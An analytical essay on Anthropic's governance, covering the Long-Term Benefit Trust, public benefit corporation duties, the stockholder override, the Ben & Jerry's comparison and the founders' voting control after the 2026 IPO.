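Anthropic similarly argues that its safety research depends on building frontier models, and that building them depends on commercial success. Daniel Colson, director of the AI Policy Institute, a research nonprofit, thinks the company's overwhelming priority is keeping up at the frontier. In TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*, he predicts that a board short of money would feel obliged to consider a partnership with a large technology company. If nearly every profitable step also counts as serving the mission, the mission will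 seldom rule one out. The need for capital gives a company a reason to prefer light constraints, but it does not show that the constraints it keeps have any force.

### Every charter can change

Critics emphasise that stockholders can rewrite the Trust. Defenders reply that almost any charter can be amended, so what matters is how hard it is to amend.

A commenter on Stein-Perlman's post, writing as Cullen, gave the most careful version of this defence. Cullen thought "powerless" was a huge overstatement, because institutions nearly always act under legal and political limits. Congress can override a US president's veto, but nobody concludes that presidents have no power. Cullen would call the Trust powerless only if investors could trivially stop it from overriding their financial interests, for example by a simple majority vote, the normal standard of corporate control. Cullen put the probability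 that they could below 5%, because Anthropic had said that a change required a supermajority.

Another commenter, Larks, answered that some presidents do effectively lack a veto because their opponents hold a disciplined supermajority in the legislature. The power of a company's trustees likewise depends on who holds the shares, even when the charter is the same. If overriding the trustees takes 75% of the votes, they are fairly safe when a thousand unrelated investors hold the shares, but three allied investors holding 80% can quickly override them.

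Stein-Perlman's original worry was that Amazon and Google might be such investors. Brian Israel, then Anthropic's general counsel, told TIME that neither company owned voting shares, so neither would count towards a supermajority. A commenter called Ebenezer Dukakis suggested a different protection, weighting each stockholder's vote by the square root (or the logarithm) of the holding. Under the square-root rule, an investor with 10,000 shares would have 100 votes, while 100 employees with 100 shares each would have 1,000 votes between them. Dukakis noted that a large investor could defeat the rule by splitting its stake among shell companies, and thought shares might have to lose their votes when their original owner sold them.

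Critics now have a stronger answer than the one about Amazon and Google. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees join them. Employees may side with management, as OpenAI's staff did when they pressed for Altman's return in 2023, rather than balance profit-seeking investors as Dukakis had hoped. A high threshold may therefore do little to protect the trustees from the people who run the company, even though it protects them from outside investors.

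Cullen is right to correct the critics. A corporate form can constrain a company even if it can be amended, and a supermajority rule is some obstacle to amending it. But Cullen does not show that any particular form binds, because that depends on the exact threshold and on who holds the votes.

### Permission removes an excuse

The balancing duty lets PBC directors favour the public without requiring them to do so to any particular degree. Critics see this as a fatal weakness. Defenders answer that permission is valuable because executives who put profit first often claim, sometimes correctly, that the law leaves them no choice.

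In La Nación's November 2026 report *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, imagines that Twitter's directors had thought Elon Musk the wrong person to police the public square. Even then, refusing his offer would have breached their duties to shareholders, because the offer was so far above their advisers' valuation. Gadinis argues that a public benefit charter is meant to prevent that situation. The *Drakes Landing* ruling of July 2026 supports his argument, since it released directors of public benefit corporations from the ordinary duty to seek the best price when they sell control.

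Permission can also change boardroom arguments before anyone sues. A director who wants to delay a model no longer has to prove that the delay will pay for itself, and a colleague who wants to launch cannot end the discussion by invoking shareholders' rights. If the board launches anyway, it has to defend the choice on its merits.

Anthropic strengthens this protection by warning investors in advance. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, the company says in the filing that its public purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, even if this hurts near-term shareholder value. The Straits Times quotes a broader warning that the company's decisions may conflict with "short, medium or long-term financial interests". Investors who buy shares after reading these warnings have less cause to complain when such a conflict arises.

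The critics' best answer is that permission helps only a board that already wants to use it. Gadinis's imagined directors wanted to refuse Musk but faced a legal obstacle. A PBC board would be just as free to accept if it wanted to.

A statute can protect directors from shareholders' lawsuits, but much of the pressure on AI companies comes from elsewhere, including the risk of losing customers. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, expects the real test to come when public benefit becomes costly. She asks whether American developers will rethink their guardrails if Chinese open-source models will answer almost anything.

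The Twitter example also doesn't fit Anthropic well. The founders' voting majority would probably let them block an unwanted sale whatever the company's legal form. Permission would matter more if the founders and directors wanted to forgo revenue and other shareholders challenged the decision in court.

The reply still supports the view that PBC status is useful, but it describes a permission rather than a constraint, and companies blur the difference when they describe the form. On the cover of its filing, Anthropic states that it is "required to balance" shareholders' interests with those of the public. Israel had called PBC status a flexibility and not a mandate. Both descriptions are accurate, but a reader who saw only Anthropic's could easily expect more from the law than it provides.

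### Influence without a public clash

A corporate structure might also constrain a company in ways that outsiders never see. Trustees could choose directors who take safety seriously. Those directors would ask harder questions about a risky launch, and executives who expected the questions would change their plans before bringing them to the board, leaving no dismissal, leak or resignation to report.

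Anthropic had something like this in mind when it called the Trust "a different kind of stockholder". It expected most directors to be accountable to the Trust as well as to stockholders, and so to have an incentive to weigh the public's interests when the stakes were highest. TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity (And Its Own Untraditional Board)* (December 2023) likewise predicted that directors would not easily forget who had nominated them or why.

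The law professor Gillian Hadfield, who had advised OpenAI on policy and spoken with Anthropic while it was structuring the Trust, gave the approach qualified support in the same article. She was "proud and supportive" of companies that thought structurally about the risks, but she could imagine a crisis like OpenAI's at Anthropic. Israel had assured investors and clients that this could not happen. If Hadfield was right, the Trust had more real power than critics supposed, and investors faced more risk than Israel suggested.

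Some of the best evidence against the selection argument comes from Anthropic. Israel told TIME that directors whom the Trust elects still owe fiduciary duties to stockholders. TIME concluded that in practice they would face incentives similar to those of other directors, which would limit the Trust's influence. An Anthropic spokesperson told TheWrap that the Trust could not remove the chief executive or any other employee, even after it had appointed three of the five directors. The directors presumably could, since boards hire and dismiss chief executives, but the trustees would have to rely on them to act.

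Gadinis similarly points out that, under the structure in the IPO filing, trustees who disagree with the directors cannot decide the matter themselves and would have to go to the trouble of removing them. He doubts that the trustees could always remove a majority, because the Trust directly controls only three of the seven seats and needs a board committee's consent to fill or vacate a fourth.

The selection argument also depends on whom the trustees choose. In May 2024 they elected their first director, Jay Kreps, the chief executive of the data company Confluent. In October 2026 the board's safety and risk committee consisted of Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official, according to a Reuters report in Hong Kong's The Standard. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust still looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety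 body".

That criticism is fair if the Trust's job is to supply technical expertise. It is weaker if the job is to supply directors who can stand up to a chief executive. The head of a drug company also knows something about testing a product before release. But a director's career is weak evidence of how they would vote on a profitable and dangerous model. Board minutes showing that the Trust's directors had changed such a decision would be much better evidence.

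Gadinis also argues that, as a listed company, Anthropic will have to answer many more questions and will want investors to trust the answers. He thinks this disclosure incentive could be as powerful as other mechanisms in the company's structure. He may be right, but any listed company would have the same incentive, even one with no stated mission. Google and Microsoft, which have conventional structures, already publish regular updates on responsible AI.

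Disclosure also gives its readers no control over the company. *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), a commentary in the Los Angeles Times, counts 42 uses of "Company Purpose" in the 318-page prospectus and notes the admission that the company cannot assure investors of achieving it. The commentary argues that public shareholders will have to trust the founders to do the right thing, because they will have no say in how the company is run. Shareholders who lose that trust can at least sell their shares, but people outside the company bear its risks whether or not they own any.

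The selection mechanism in this reply remains plausible, but little public evidence supports it. The disclosure half is mostly an argument for listing on a stock market. The only part specific to the mission-bound form is the trustees' right to information and to advance notice of major changes, which could let them object before a decision is final.

### Whether anything could count against the charge

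The last reply is that the critique may be unfalsifiable, because critics count opposite outcomes as support for it. They call a mission-bound form inert if a company keeps it and nothing dramatic happens, and if the company drops it, they call that proof that the commitment was never serious.

Stein-Perlman came close to this in his answer to Cullen. He suggested that the Trust might make the board slightly better, that investors might abolish it, or that the trustees might loudly resign. "Regardless", he wrote, the Trust was very subordinate to the investors and would not be able to do much. He took all three of these very different outcomes to be consistent with his view.

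Elementary probability shows what is wrong with counting every outcome as confirmation. Before anyone knows what the company will do, a critic's confidence that the form is empty should equal a weighted average:

P(empty) = P(empty | kept) × P(kept) + P(empty | dropped) × P(dropped)

Keeping the form and dropping it cannot both raise the critic's confidence that it is empty. Suppose the critic is 60% confident that the form is empty and thinks there is a 70% chance that the company will keep it. If dropping the form would raise the critic's confidence to 80%, keeping it has to lower that confidence to about 51%.

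A company's decision to drop a corporate form is weak evidence that the form had no effect, since owners have little reason to accept bad publicity to remove a rule that never hindered them. It is much better evidence that the form was fragile, meaning that it had some force but the people it restrained could remove it. The end of OpenAI's profit cap fits this description, because the cap had made fundraising harder.

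Critics can avoid the objection by saying which of the two they mean and what would change their minds. Much of Stein-Perlman's argument already meets this standard. He identified the documents and percentages that would show whether stockholders could easily overrule the trustees, so publishing them could have proved him wrong without any crisis. Another commenter, Habryka, put the probability that the Trust was powerless above 10% and offered to bet on it. Cullen first asked how Habryka defined "powerless", which they would need to agree on to settle a bet.

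Defenders are open to the same objection. They can say that a quiet Trust works through its choice of directors, that a combative one works through confrontation, and that one rewritten by stockholders was an experiment that needed correcting. They can even count secrecy in the Trust's favour. Zachary Brown, another commenter, suggested that Anthropic might be hiding the terms because they were strong and would alarm investors who remembered OpenAI's crisis. Stein-Perlman replied that the company sometimes boasted about the Trust's independence, and quoted Dario Amodei describing investors who feared that a "body of random people" could steer the company against shareholder value.

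Even a dramatic event may not show whether a constraint is real. Larks thought it fair to call OpenAI's board effectively powerless to remove Altman, given how the attempt ended. Cullen believed the dismissal could have worked under slightly different circumstances, and pointed out that prediction markets in the following days often put the chance of Altman's prompt return well below 50%. Larks replied that the odds reflected only what traders knew, and that the dismissal might have been bound to fail because of facts they could not see, such as the strength of Microsoft's position. Cullen accepted that this was possible. Larks had the better of this exchange, because traders can be unsure about an outcome that is already settled.

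The unfalsifiability objection therefore works against critics who infer that a structure is empty only because it has not visibly acted, but not against claims about its specific terms or predictions made in advance. For example, if the Trust removed a director for approving an unsafe launch and the replacement it chose kept the seat, anyone who had called the Trust powerless would have been wrong. If the founders and employees instead rewrote the Trust to reverse the removal, the Trust's defenders could reasonably call the change a correction only if they could say what the trustees had got wrong.

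## The opposite worry: mission guardians with too much power

Critics of governance-washing fear that mission guardians will be too weak. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026), Jesse Fried, a professor at Harvard Law School, and Idan Reiter, a doctoral candidate there, agree that this may happen but argue that guardians may also be too strong. They study companies that take money from profit-seeking investors and then let self-appointed guardians override those investors to pursue a conflicting mission. They know of only three such companies: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic.

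Fried and Reiter argue that mission guardians are hard to hold accountable. Shareholders can replace an ordinary director who performs badly, and a company can tie a manager's pay to profit. Neither method works on a guardian whom investors cannot remove and whose goal, such as benefiting humanity, has no agreed measure. The people the mission is supposed to benefit have no vote either, and Fried and Reiter call these guardians "agents without principals". Such guardians may give in to commercial pressure, as the usual criticism predicts, or pursue their own idea of the mission at great cost.

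A guardian may rightly sacrifice profit for the mission, so harm to investors is not by itself a failure. Fried and Reiter reserve the term "double trouble" for guardians who harm investors and also bring about the opposite of what they believe their mission requires. They call this danger "Ben & Jerry's risk" after the company where they think it first happened.

### The independent board at Ben & Jerry's

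In 2000 the consumer goods group Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's, a Vermont ice cream maker with progressive politics. To secure the deal, Unilever agreed to share power over the subsidiary with an independent board. Unilever would appoint the chief executive and control finance and operations. The board would look after the social mission, charitable giving and the "essential integrity" of the brand, and could block uses of the trademark that it reasonably judged inconsistent with that integrity.

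Unilever owned the whole company but filled only two of the board's eleven seats. The other nine directors, who guarded the company's mission, elected their own successors, and nobody could remove one of them unless a majority of the nine asked for it.

For two decades the two sides kept their disputes private. In 2008 the chief executive proposed closing a plant in Waterbury, Vermont. According to a complaint the board later filed in court, the directors objected that the closure would be inconsistent with the social mission, and Unilever agreed to keep the plant open. If that account is accurate, the guardians changed a business decision without a public dispute.

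### The dispute over sales in occupied territory

Avi Zinger had made and sold Ben & Jerry's in Israel under licence since the late 1980s, and he also sold it in Israeli-occupied territory. Around 2014, campaigners began pressing the board to end those sales. In July 2020, the board, chaired by Anuradha Mittal, told management to plan to end distribution in Israeli settlements. A year later, over Unilever's objections, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew Zinger's licence when it expired at the end of 2022.

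The announcement added that the company would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The chief executive had inserted that sentence against the board's wishes, and the board publicly disowned it. Fried and Reiter argue that Ben & Jerry's could not have left the territories and stayed in Israel, because Israeli law forbids companies from refusing sales based on location.

The backlash fell mainly on Unilever. More than 30 US states had laws against dealing with or investing in companies that boycott Israel, and at least six ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. Zinger, whose licence the board had tried to end, also sued. Unilever settled with him in June 2022 by giving him ownership of the business in Israel and the territories, with permanent rights to run it under Hebrew and Arabic versions of the brand.

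The board sued Unilever the following month for breaching the merger agreement. They reached a confidential settlement that December, and later court filings revealed some of the terms. Unilever agreed to buy almonds from Palestinian growers and to provide $5 million for human rights and humanitarian groups. Mittal would choose the groups, subject to Unilever's reasonable consent. Unilever rejected her first choices, and an arbitrator found the refusal reasonable. In November 2024 the board sued again, alleging that Unilever had blocked donations and suppressed its statements.

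Unilever spun off its ice cream brands as The Magnum Ice Cream Company in December 2025. Magnum introduced a retroactive nine-year term limit at Ben & Jerry's, which disqualified Mittal and two colleagues. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct, leaving only the two company appointees on the board. Marrow reports in *Ben & Jerry's Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company* that the brand's charitable foundation joined the directors' lawsuit after Magnum stopped funding the foundation. Magnum replied that its governance changes were "wholly aligned with the merger agreement".

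On 21 August 2026 a federal judge dismissed major portions of the lawsuit, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026). Wells-Spackman (2026), in *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*, reports that several claims about corporate control and financial obligations survived. Five days after the ruling, Ben & Jerry's announced three new independent directors and signalled that it would replace the foundation. Co-founder Ben Cohen said the company had appointed the directors improperly and was trying to undermine the social mission's independence. A spokesperson said the appointments gave Ben & Jerry's the right governance under the merger agreement.

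### Whether the guardians caused double trouble

Fried has disclosed that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper. This is a reason to check how well the evidence supports both halves of the "double trouble" conclusion, though it does not discredit the account.

The lawsuits and divestments in the claim about investors certainly happened, but the larger losses are harder to attribute to the board. Fried and Reiter report that Unilever lost almost $10 billion in market value around the time of the announcement, though they note that it also released disappointing results then. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, gives the loss as $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months. More unrelated causes could have affected the price over that longer period. She puts the state divestments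 at almost $1 billion, less than 1% of Unilever's market value of about $150 billion.

The board failed to stop the sales, but that may not show that it had too much power. Unilever defeated the board with powers Unilever had kept for itself. A board with an effective veto over the transfer to Zinger might have got what it wanted. Fried and Reiter also concede that the directors may have cared more about taking a stand than about succeeding, and the settlement did bring money to causes the directors supported.

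*Social Mission Impossible* (2024), a law review article that predates Fried and Reiter's paper, draws the opposite lesson from Ben & Jerry's. It argues that the two-tier structure exposes a social mission to "an unchecked parent corporation" with different motives, and it calls for fiduciary-like obligations to protect wholly owned benefit corporations.

Magnum's removal of the directors strengthens that reading. Fried and Reiter respond that the move's legality is disputed, and that for over four years everyone involved acted as though the directors were unaccountable. But if the courts uphold the new term limit, the paper's main example of irremovable guardians will turn out to be directors whom the owner could remove by amending the bylaws.

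### The override as a kill switch

Fried and Reiter see the same pattern in OpenAI's failed dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023. He stayed, while most of the directors and several safety-minded researchers left. They think OpenAI's 2025 restructuring did little to reduce the risk. They regard Anthropic as safer for investors, mainly because of the stockholder override, which the company's lawyers called a failsafe and Fried and Reiter call a "kill switch".

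Fried and Reiter expect investors' power to remove the guardians to work mostly as a deterrent, an effect Zach Stein-Perlman had also described in 2024. Fried told Gioino that the guardians can push the company in a certain direction, "but they can't go too far". If deterrence fails, Fried and Reiter write in a summary of the paper, "investors can dump them".

The danger is that stockholders would also remove trustees who were right. Fried and Reiter think this is unlikely. They expect few investors to oppose the trustees when humanity is actually at risk, and they think fear of public criticism or government intervention might restrain any who did.

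This is the weakest step in their argument. Trustees and stockholders are more likely to disagree about whether a model endangers humanity than about whether to release one they agree is dangerous, and stockholders with billions of dollars at stake have a reason to think the danger isn't real. Suppose that, over many years, the trustees' directors block ten launches, six of them dangerous and four harmless. If stockholders intervene whenever a delay is expensive, they will reverse correct decisions along with mistaken ones. The switch helps the mission only if stockholders can tell the two apart, and they can't judge how dangerous a model is from the cost of delaying it.

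Fried and Reiter acknowledge that the switch makes Anthropic's guardians more likely to do too little. Governance Intelligence's *OpenAI, Anthropic and the governance risks of 'self-appointed mission guardians'* (2026) also notes this trade-off but, like Gioino, mostly reports the paper's argument rather than disputing it.

### What this means for the washing charge

Stein-Perlman and Harvard's Fried and Reiter agree that the override weakens the trustees. Stein-Perlman took it as a sign that the Trust might be powerless, while Fried and Reiter think it shows that the designers were prudent. The clause alone doesn't show which reading is right, since either a cautious or a cynical founder could have written it.

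The Ben & Jerry's case counts against the broadest version of the washing charge, because it shows that guardians can draw a multinational into years of litigation. But guardians can have the power to disrupt a company without the power to make it serve a mission. The Ben & Jerry's board imposed real costs on Unilever and still could not stop the sales. A critic could accept Fried and Reiter's whole account of the dispute and still conclude that guardians do not reliably bind a company to its purpose.

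The argument also does little to help Anthropic against its critics. Fried and Reiter consider Anthropic's trustees less dangerous to investors than OpenAI's guardians largely because the trustees have less power. That may reassure investors, but it should make the public more cautious about relying on the Trust.

Fried and Reiter also warn regulators not to count on companies to adopt guardians voluntarily. They expect few to do so, at least without a kill switch. If only one or two companies had guardians, they argue, the public would benefit little, because competitors without guardians would rush to take up any profitable project those companies abandoned. Here they agree with the critics who want direct regulation.

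### How far the precedent reaches

Fried and Reiter do not claim that what they call fully insulated guardians will always fail. Only Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI have had such guardians. Fried and Reiter exclude Patagonia and Bosch, which have mission-based controllers but no outside investors. They also exclude the chocolate maker Hershey, where a charitable trust relies on the company's profits to fund a school, so its interests largely match those of other shareholders. These exclusions are reasonable, but they leave only two cases, and one of those failures came after twenty years of tolerable cooperation.

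Ben & Jerry's was also a small subsidiary of a very large company, Unilever, so its directors could cause losses far greater than the value of the business they were guarding. Unilever had agreed to the arrangement, but its own shareholders had bought into a general consumer goods business. Anthropic has no such parent, and its investors put their money directly into a company with a declared mission. OpenAI went further, warning its early investors to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation".

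The subject of the dispute also matters, because much of the damage came from consumer boycotts and from state laws about Israel, which a decision to delay an AI model would not trigger. Fried and Reiter themselves argue that the board had gone beyond its historical mission, which covered issues such as sustainability, philanthropy and opposition to genetically modified ingredients. If so, the case partly shows what happens when nobody enforces the limits of a mandate. Trustees who objected to a dangerous AI model would be acting on the main concern of their mandate.

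The comparison is more persuasive about succession. The independent directors of 2000 had served quietly on the company's old board, and few people could have predicted what their successors would do two decades later. Anthropic's trustees also choose their successors, so a structure that works well with the present trustees may work badly with later ones.

### Who would hold the switch after the IPO

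On 1 June 2026, the day Anthropic confidentially filed for its IPO, Fried acknowledged to Gioino that the company's arrangement was still untested. The prospectus Anthropic published in October affects a central assumption of his paper with Reiter, but neither of them appears to have commented on it.

They had treated the kill switch as protection for investors. They recognised that co-founders willing to give up financial returns might obstruct its use, but presumed that an IPO would dilute each founder's stake, which appeared to be slightly less than 2% of the equity. Instead, the founders' Class F share preserves their voting majority after the IPO. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, all holders of the publicly offered Class A shares will together have 49.9% of the general votes.

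If Mowshowitz is right that founders and employees can together overrule the Trust, the switch would not work as Fried and Reiter describe. Founders could protect trustees whom outside investors wanted to remove, making the Trust stronger against investors than Fried and Reiter assume. They could also help remove trustees who had challenged management, even if outside investors had no complaint. Fried and Reiter defend the switch as a safeguard for investors, but that defense does not justify giving the power to executives whom the trustees' directors oversee.

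## Who can override Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

The rules on who can override the trustees have changed since Anthropic set up the Trust in 2023, and outsiders have never seen all of them. Some are in the company's certificate of incorporation, which anyone can obtain from the State of Delaware. Others are in the trust agreement, a contract that Anthropic kept private for at least three years.

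### What the trustees received in 2023

According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the company amended its charter at the close of its Series C funding round to create Class T shares, which only the Trust may hold. These shares give the trustees their main power, the right to elect directors. According to Morley and colleagues, the lawyers who drafted the arrangement, the Trust could first elect one of the company's five directors, then two and finally three, as time passed or as the company reached fundraising milestones. The Trust's directors would be a minority until the last stage.

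Outsiders found the timetable hard to follow. Stein-Perlman at first understood only that the Trust would be able to elect a majority by 2027. After obtaining the certificate from the State of Delaware, he reported in AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* that the last two stages would come in July and November 2024. The version of that post on the discussion forum LessWrong includes a clause about a milestone of $6 billion in total funds raised, so rapid fundraising may have allowed the Trust to elect a majority sooner.

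The trustees are also entitled to advance notice of certain major actions. Under the 2024 certificate, Anthropic had to give the Trust five calendar days to intervene before selling or transferring stock that carried at least half of the total votes. Stein-Perlman would have preferred a threshold of 2%, though he admitted that he did not know how much trouble that would cause the company. With the 50% threshold, a buyer could acquire 60% of the votes in three purchases of 20% each without triggering the notice requirement, unless the clause counted related purchases together.

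Notice of a planned sale gives the trustees a few days to persuade the directors to stop it, or to replace directors who refuse, but no power to veto it themselves. The right to notice is therefore much more useful to a Trust that controls most of the board than to one that has elected a single director.

Morley and colleagues explain that the trustees themselves have a legal duty to use their powers to make the company combine its pursuit of profit with its mission. Since a purpose trust has no beneficiaries who could sue, Delaware law lets the trust agreement name someone else to enforce it. Anthropic's agreement names the company and groups of stockholders who have held enough of its equity for long enough, so those whom the trustees are supposed to restrain are the ones who can sue them.

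AI Lab Watch calls the right to enforce the Trust a seemingly straightforward way for Anthropic or its stockholders to subvert it. That may overstate the danger, because a right to enforce a trust normally lets its holder make trustees follow the trust's terms, not rewrite them. But profit is part of the Trust's purpose, so stockholders could argue that trustees who blocked a lucrative product had neglected part of their job. Even a weak claim would take up the trustees' time and force them to spend money.

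The lawyers described three ways to amend the trust agreement, the certificate and the main contracts between the company and the Trust. Trustees and directors could agree on a change, but only until the trustees could elect most of the board. That limit prevented the trustees from rewriting their own terms with the help of directors they had chosen. After November 2024, the trustees and stockholders could still agree on a change, or a large enough majority of stockholders could impose one.

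### How large a majority the 2024 certificate required

The certificate that Stein-Perlman obtained set a "Transfer Approval Threshold" for changes to the Trust's rights. Stockholders could reach it in two ways. Both became harder in November 2025, a year after the Trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board.

| Route | Before November 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate votes, all three required | A majority of the founders' voting common stock; a majority of the Series A preferred stock; a majority of the other voting preferred stock | 75% of the founders' voting common stock; 50% of the Series A preferred stock; 75% of the other voting preferred stock |
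| One combined vote | 75% of all general votes | 85% of all general votes |

Series A preferred stock is the stock the company sold in its first main funding round. Neither route counted the Trust's own shares or non-voting preferred stock.

The separate votes could require far less overall support than the combined vote. Suppose the founders held 20% of all general votes, Series A investors 20%, other preferred investors 50% and everyone else 10%. Before November 2025, bare majorities of the first three groups would have come to just over 45% of all votes. After that date, the same route would have required 62.5%, well below the 85% required in the combined vote. However, each of the three groups had a veto in the separate votes, so investors could not have used this route without the founders.

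Anthropic publicly described the requirement for overriding the Trust as "sufficiently large supermajorities". Three bare majorities do not fit that description. AI Lab Watch calls the wording odd and misleading if it refers to these clauses, but acknowledges that Anthropic may have been describing the trust agreement instead. Cullen's defence of the Trust relied on the same wording.

The certificate contained a protection that neither side had known about. Changing the clauses on the Trust's shares also required the votes of at least 75% of the board, or four directors on a board of five. Once the Trust had elected three of the five, the stockholders would have needed at least two of those three to vote for a change, even if both of the other directors supported it. Stein-Perlman thought this would protect the Trust very well against changes to the certificate, although it could do so only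 if the trustees filled their seats.

He also found two clauses that seemed to rule out an override. As he read them, the Class T stock would exist until the Trust chose to convert it, and Anthropic could not take away its holder's powers while the stock existed. That conflicts with having a threshold for changing those powers without the Trust. He called his reading "crazy", suspected he had misunderstood the document and asked for a corporate law expert to check it.

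### The agreement that outsiders could not read

Two years later, on 7 October 2026, the pseudonymous LessWrong user loops (2026) reached much the same conclusion in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, which described the certificate as Anthropic had amended it that September. The certificate contained no provision that let other shareholders override the Trust. It did allow conversion of the Class T stock into ordinary common stock, but this required the Trust's consent and supermajorities of several classes of stock. loops inferred that any power to dismantle the Trust must be in the trust agreement.

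It is unclear whether Anthropic removed an override from the certificate or whether the old override never worked. Morley and colleagues wrote that the certificate and the trust agreement used the same amendment rules, which suggests that the 2023 certificate had an override. The clauses that puzzled Stein-Perlman suggest that it might have been ineffective. Neither he nor loops was giving a legal opinion, and the lawyers who drafted the documents have not publicly resolved the contradiction.

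It matters whether the override is in the charter or the trust agreement because the two documents protect the Trust differently. A charter amendment ordinarily has to start with the board, so directors loyal to the Trust could refuse to propose one. The company also has to file the amendment with the state, where outsiders can find it. A trust agreement can set its own amendment procedure, which need not involve the directors. According to loops, the Trust also does not have to make any public filings about the agreement. If the override exists only in the trust agreement, the Trust's most visible protections do not cover it.

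A second private contract, the Voting Agreement, adds to the uncertainty. The certificate refers to it and implies that the Trust is a party. loops raises the possibility that it obliges the Trust to elect directors in certain ways. This is speculation, but only the agreement's text could rule it out. For example, a duty to choose from a list approved by management would make the Trust's voting rights nearly worthless without formally removing them.

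loops thought Anthropic might publish both agreements during its IPO and urged it to do so at once. Companies going public usually file their main governing documents and contracts as exhibits, so publication was a reasonable expectation. Whether it happened is unconfirmed. Neither The Standard's Reuters report on the October filing nor the Associated Press account in Boston 25 News quotes the trust agreement or gives the vote needed to amend it, though both describe the Trust's powers in some detail.

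### Five classes of share

Anthropic's lawyers revised the structure during the IPO process. *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (Legal 500, 2026), a deal lawyer's newsletter, compares the company's seven drafts of the prospectus. The first draft, which Anthropic submitted confidentially, had no special share for the founders. Under that draft, the Trust would elect most of the board and ordinary stockholders would elect the rest. A later draft added the founders' share, called Class F, which the newsletter treats as a new source of control.

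That sequence helps explain why Gioino's headline of 1 June 2026 could describe a mission that Wall Street would be able to veto. The first draft would have given investors more power than they eventually received.

The public filing of 26 October set out five classes of common stock.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share, but no more than 49.9% in total on general matters | Full |
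| N | Strategic partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Same as Class A |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | None |
| F | The co-founders' company, Founder LLC (one share) | 50.1% on general matters | None |
| T | The Trust (one share) | Elects and removes the Class T directors | None |

The Trust held 1,000 Class T shares until September 2026, when Anthropic combined them into one without changing the Trust's powers. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the company also put 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5% of its stock, into its own Public Benefit Fund. The fund can use those shares to pay for charitable work, but they carry no votes and so give it no say in how Anthropic develops AI.

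The number of votes the Class F share carries rises with the number held by Class A shareholders. If Class A shareholders have 10 billion votes between them, the Class F share carries about 10.04 billion. If the company issues another 2 billion Class A shares, the Class F share carries about 12.05 billion. Anthropic can therefore raise any amount of money without reducing the founders' majority. Lichtenberg notes that a founder could give away 98% of their stock and keep a say over the controlling vote.

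Each of the seven founders has one vote inside Founder LLC, according to Financial Express, and a majority normally decides how the LLC casts its 50.1%. Dario and Daniela Amodei, the chief executive and the president, would need at least two of the other five to form a majority. If the founders cannot form a majority, the Class F votes generally divide in the same proportions as the Class A votes. For example, if the founders deadlock and 70% of Class A votes favour a proposal, 70% of Class F votes also go in favour, and the proposal passes with 70% overall.

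The special share lasts as long as at least three founders remain in Founder LLC. If only three remained, two would form a majority and, under the reported rules, could direct more than half of the votes in one of the world's most valuable companies, except on decisions where Founder LLC requires more than a simple majority.

Anthropic amended its filing on 2 November, and its Class A shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that the offering raised a record $81.3 billion. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that the founders' and the Trust's special shares were both in place at the listing. Libnanews' *Anthropic*, a rough machine translation but one of the few accounts of the final prospectus, describes the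 same division between the founders' general votes and the Trust's appointments.

### Whether the Trust controls four seats or three

Anthropic states on the cover of its filing that the Trust "generally has the authority to elect and remove the Class T directors", where "generally" covers an important exception. These directors make up a majority of the board, and The Tech Portal counts four Trust directors out of seven.

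According to Boston 25 News, the Trust directly fills three of the seven board seats. Shareholders elect another three, and the founders' 50.1% is enough to decide those elections. The Trust nominates the seventh director, but it can appoint or remove that person only with the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control.

Suppose the board has to decide whether to delay a powerful model. The Trust's three directors want a delay and the three elected by the founders want to release it, so the seventh director has the deciding vote. If that director votes for release, the trustees lose four to three and cannot replace the director unless the committee agrees. Replacing their other three directors would not help, because those three already voted for the delay.

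The founders can refuse a nominee, but they too cannot fill the seat alone, because the Trust must nominate the director. The seventh director will therefore probably be someone acceptable to both sides. That person may be independent, or may have been chosen because nobody expected them to oppose management.

An empty seat might favour the founders. In early October 2026, one of the four Trust seats was vacant. Under the certificate that loops examined, the chief executive broke ties as long as he was a director and had no conflict of interest. If that rule survived the IPO, a three-to-three split over the model would give Dario Amodei the deciding vote. The founders would then have less reason than the Trust to compromise on a nominee, since he would keep that vote as long as they kept rejecting candidates.

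If the rule did not survive, a tied motion would fail. A tie on approving the launch would therefore stop it if management needed the board's approval. If management could launch without approval, a tie on a motion to delay would let the launch go ahead.

According to the press account, the founders are expected to control the committee. The Standard confirms that Daniela Amodei has a seat, but there is less information about the other members. Nasdaq normally requires directors independent of management to handle nominations, but it exempts "controlled companies", in which one holder or group has most of the votes for directors. The Standard attributes Anthropic's exemption to the Trust's power over the board, while Legal 500 links it to the founders' share. If The Standard is right, the Trust's power over the board has helped a founder join the committee that can reject the Trust's nominee.

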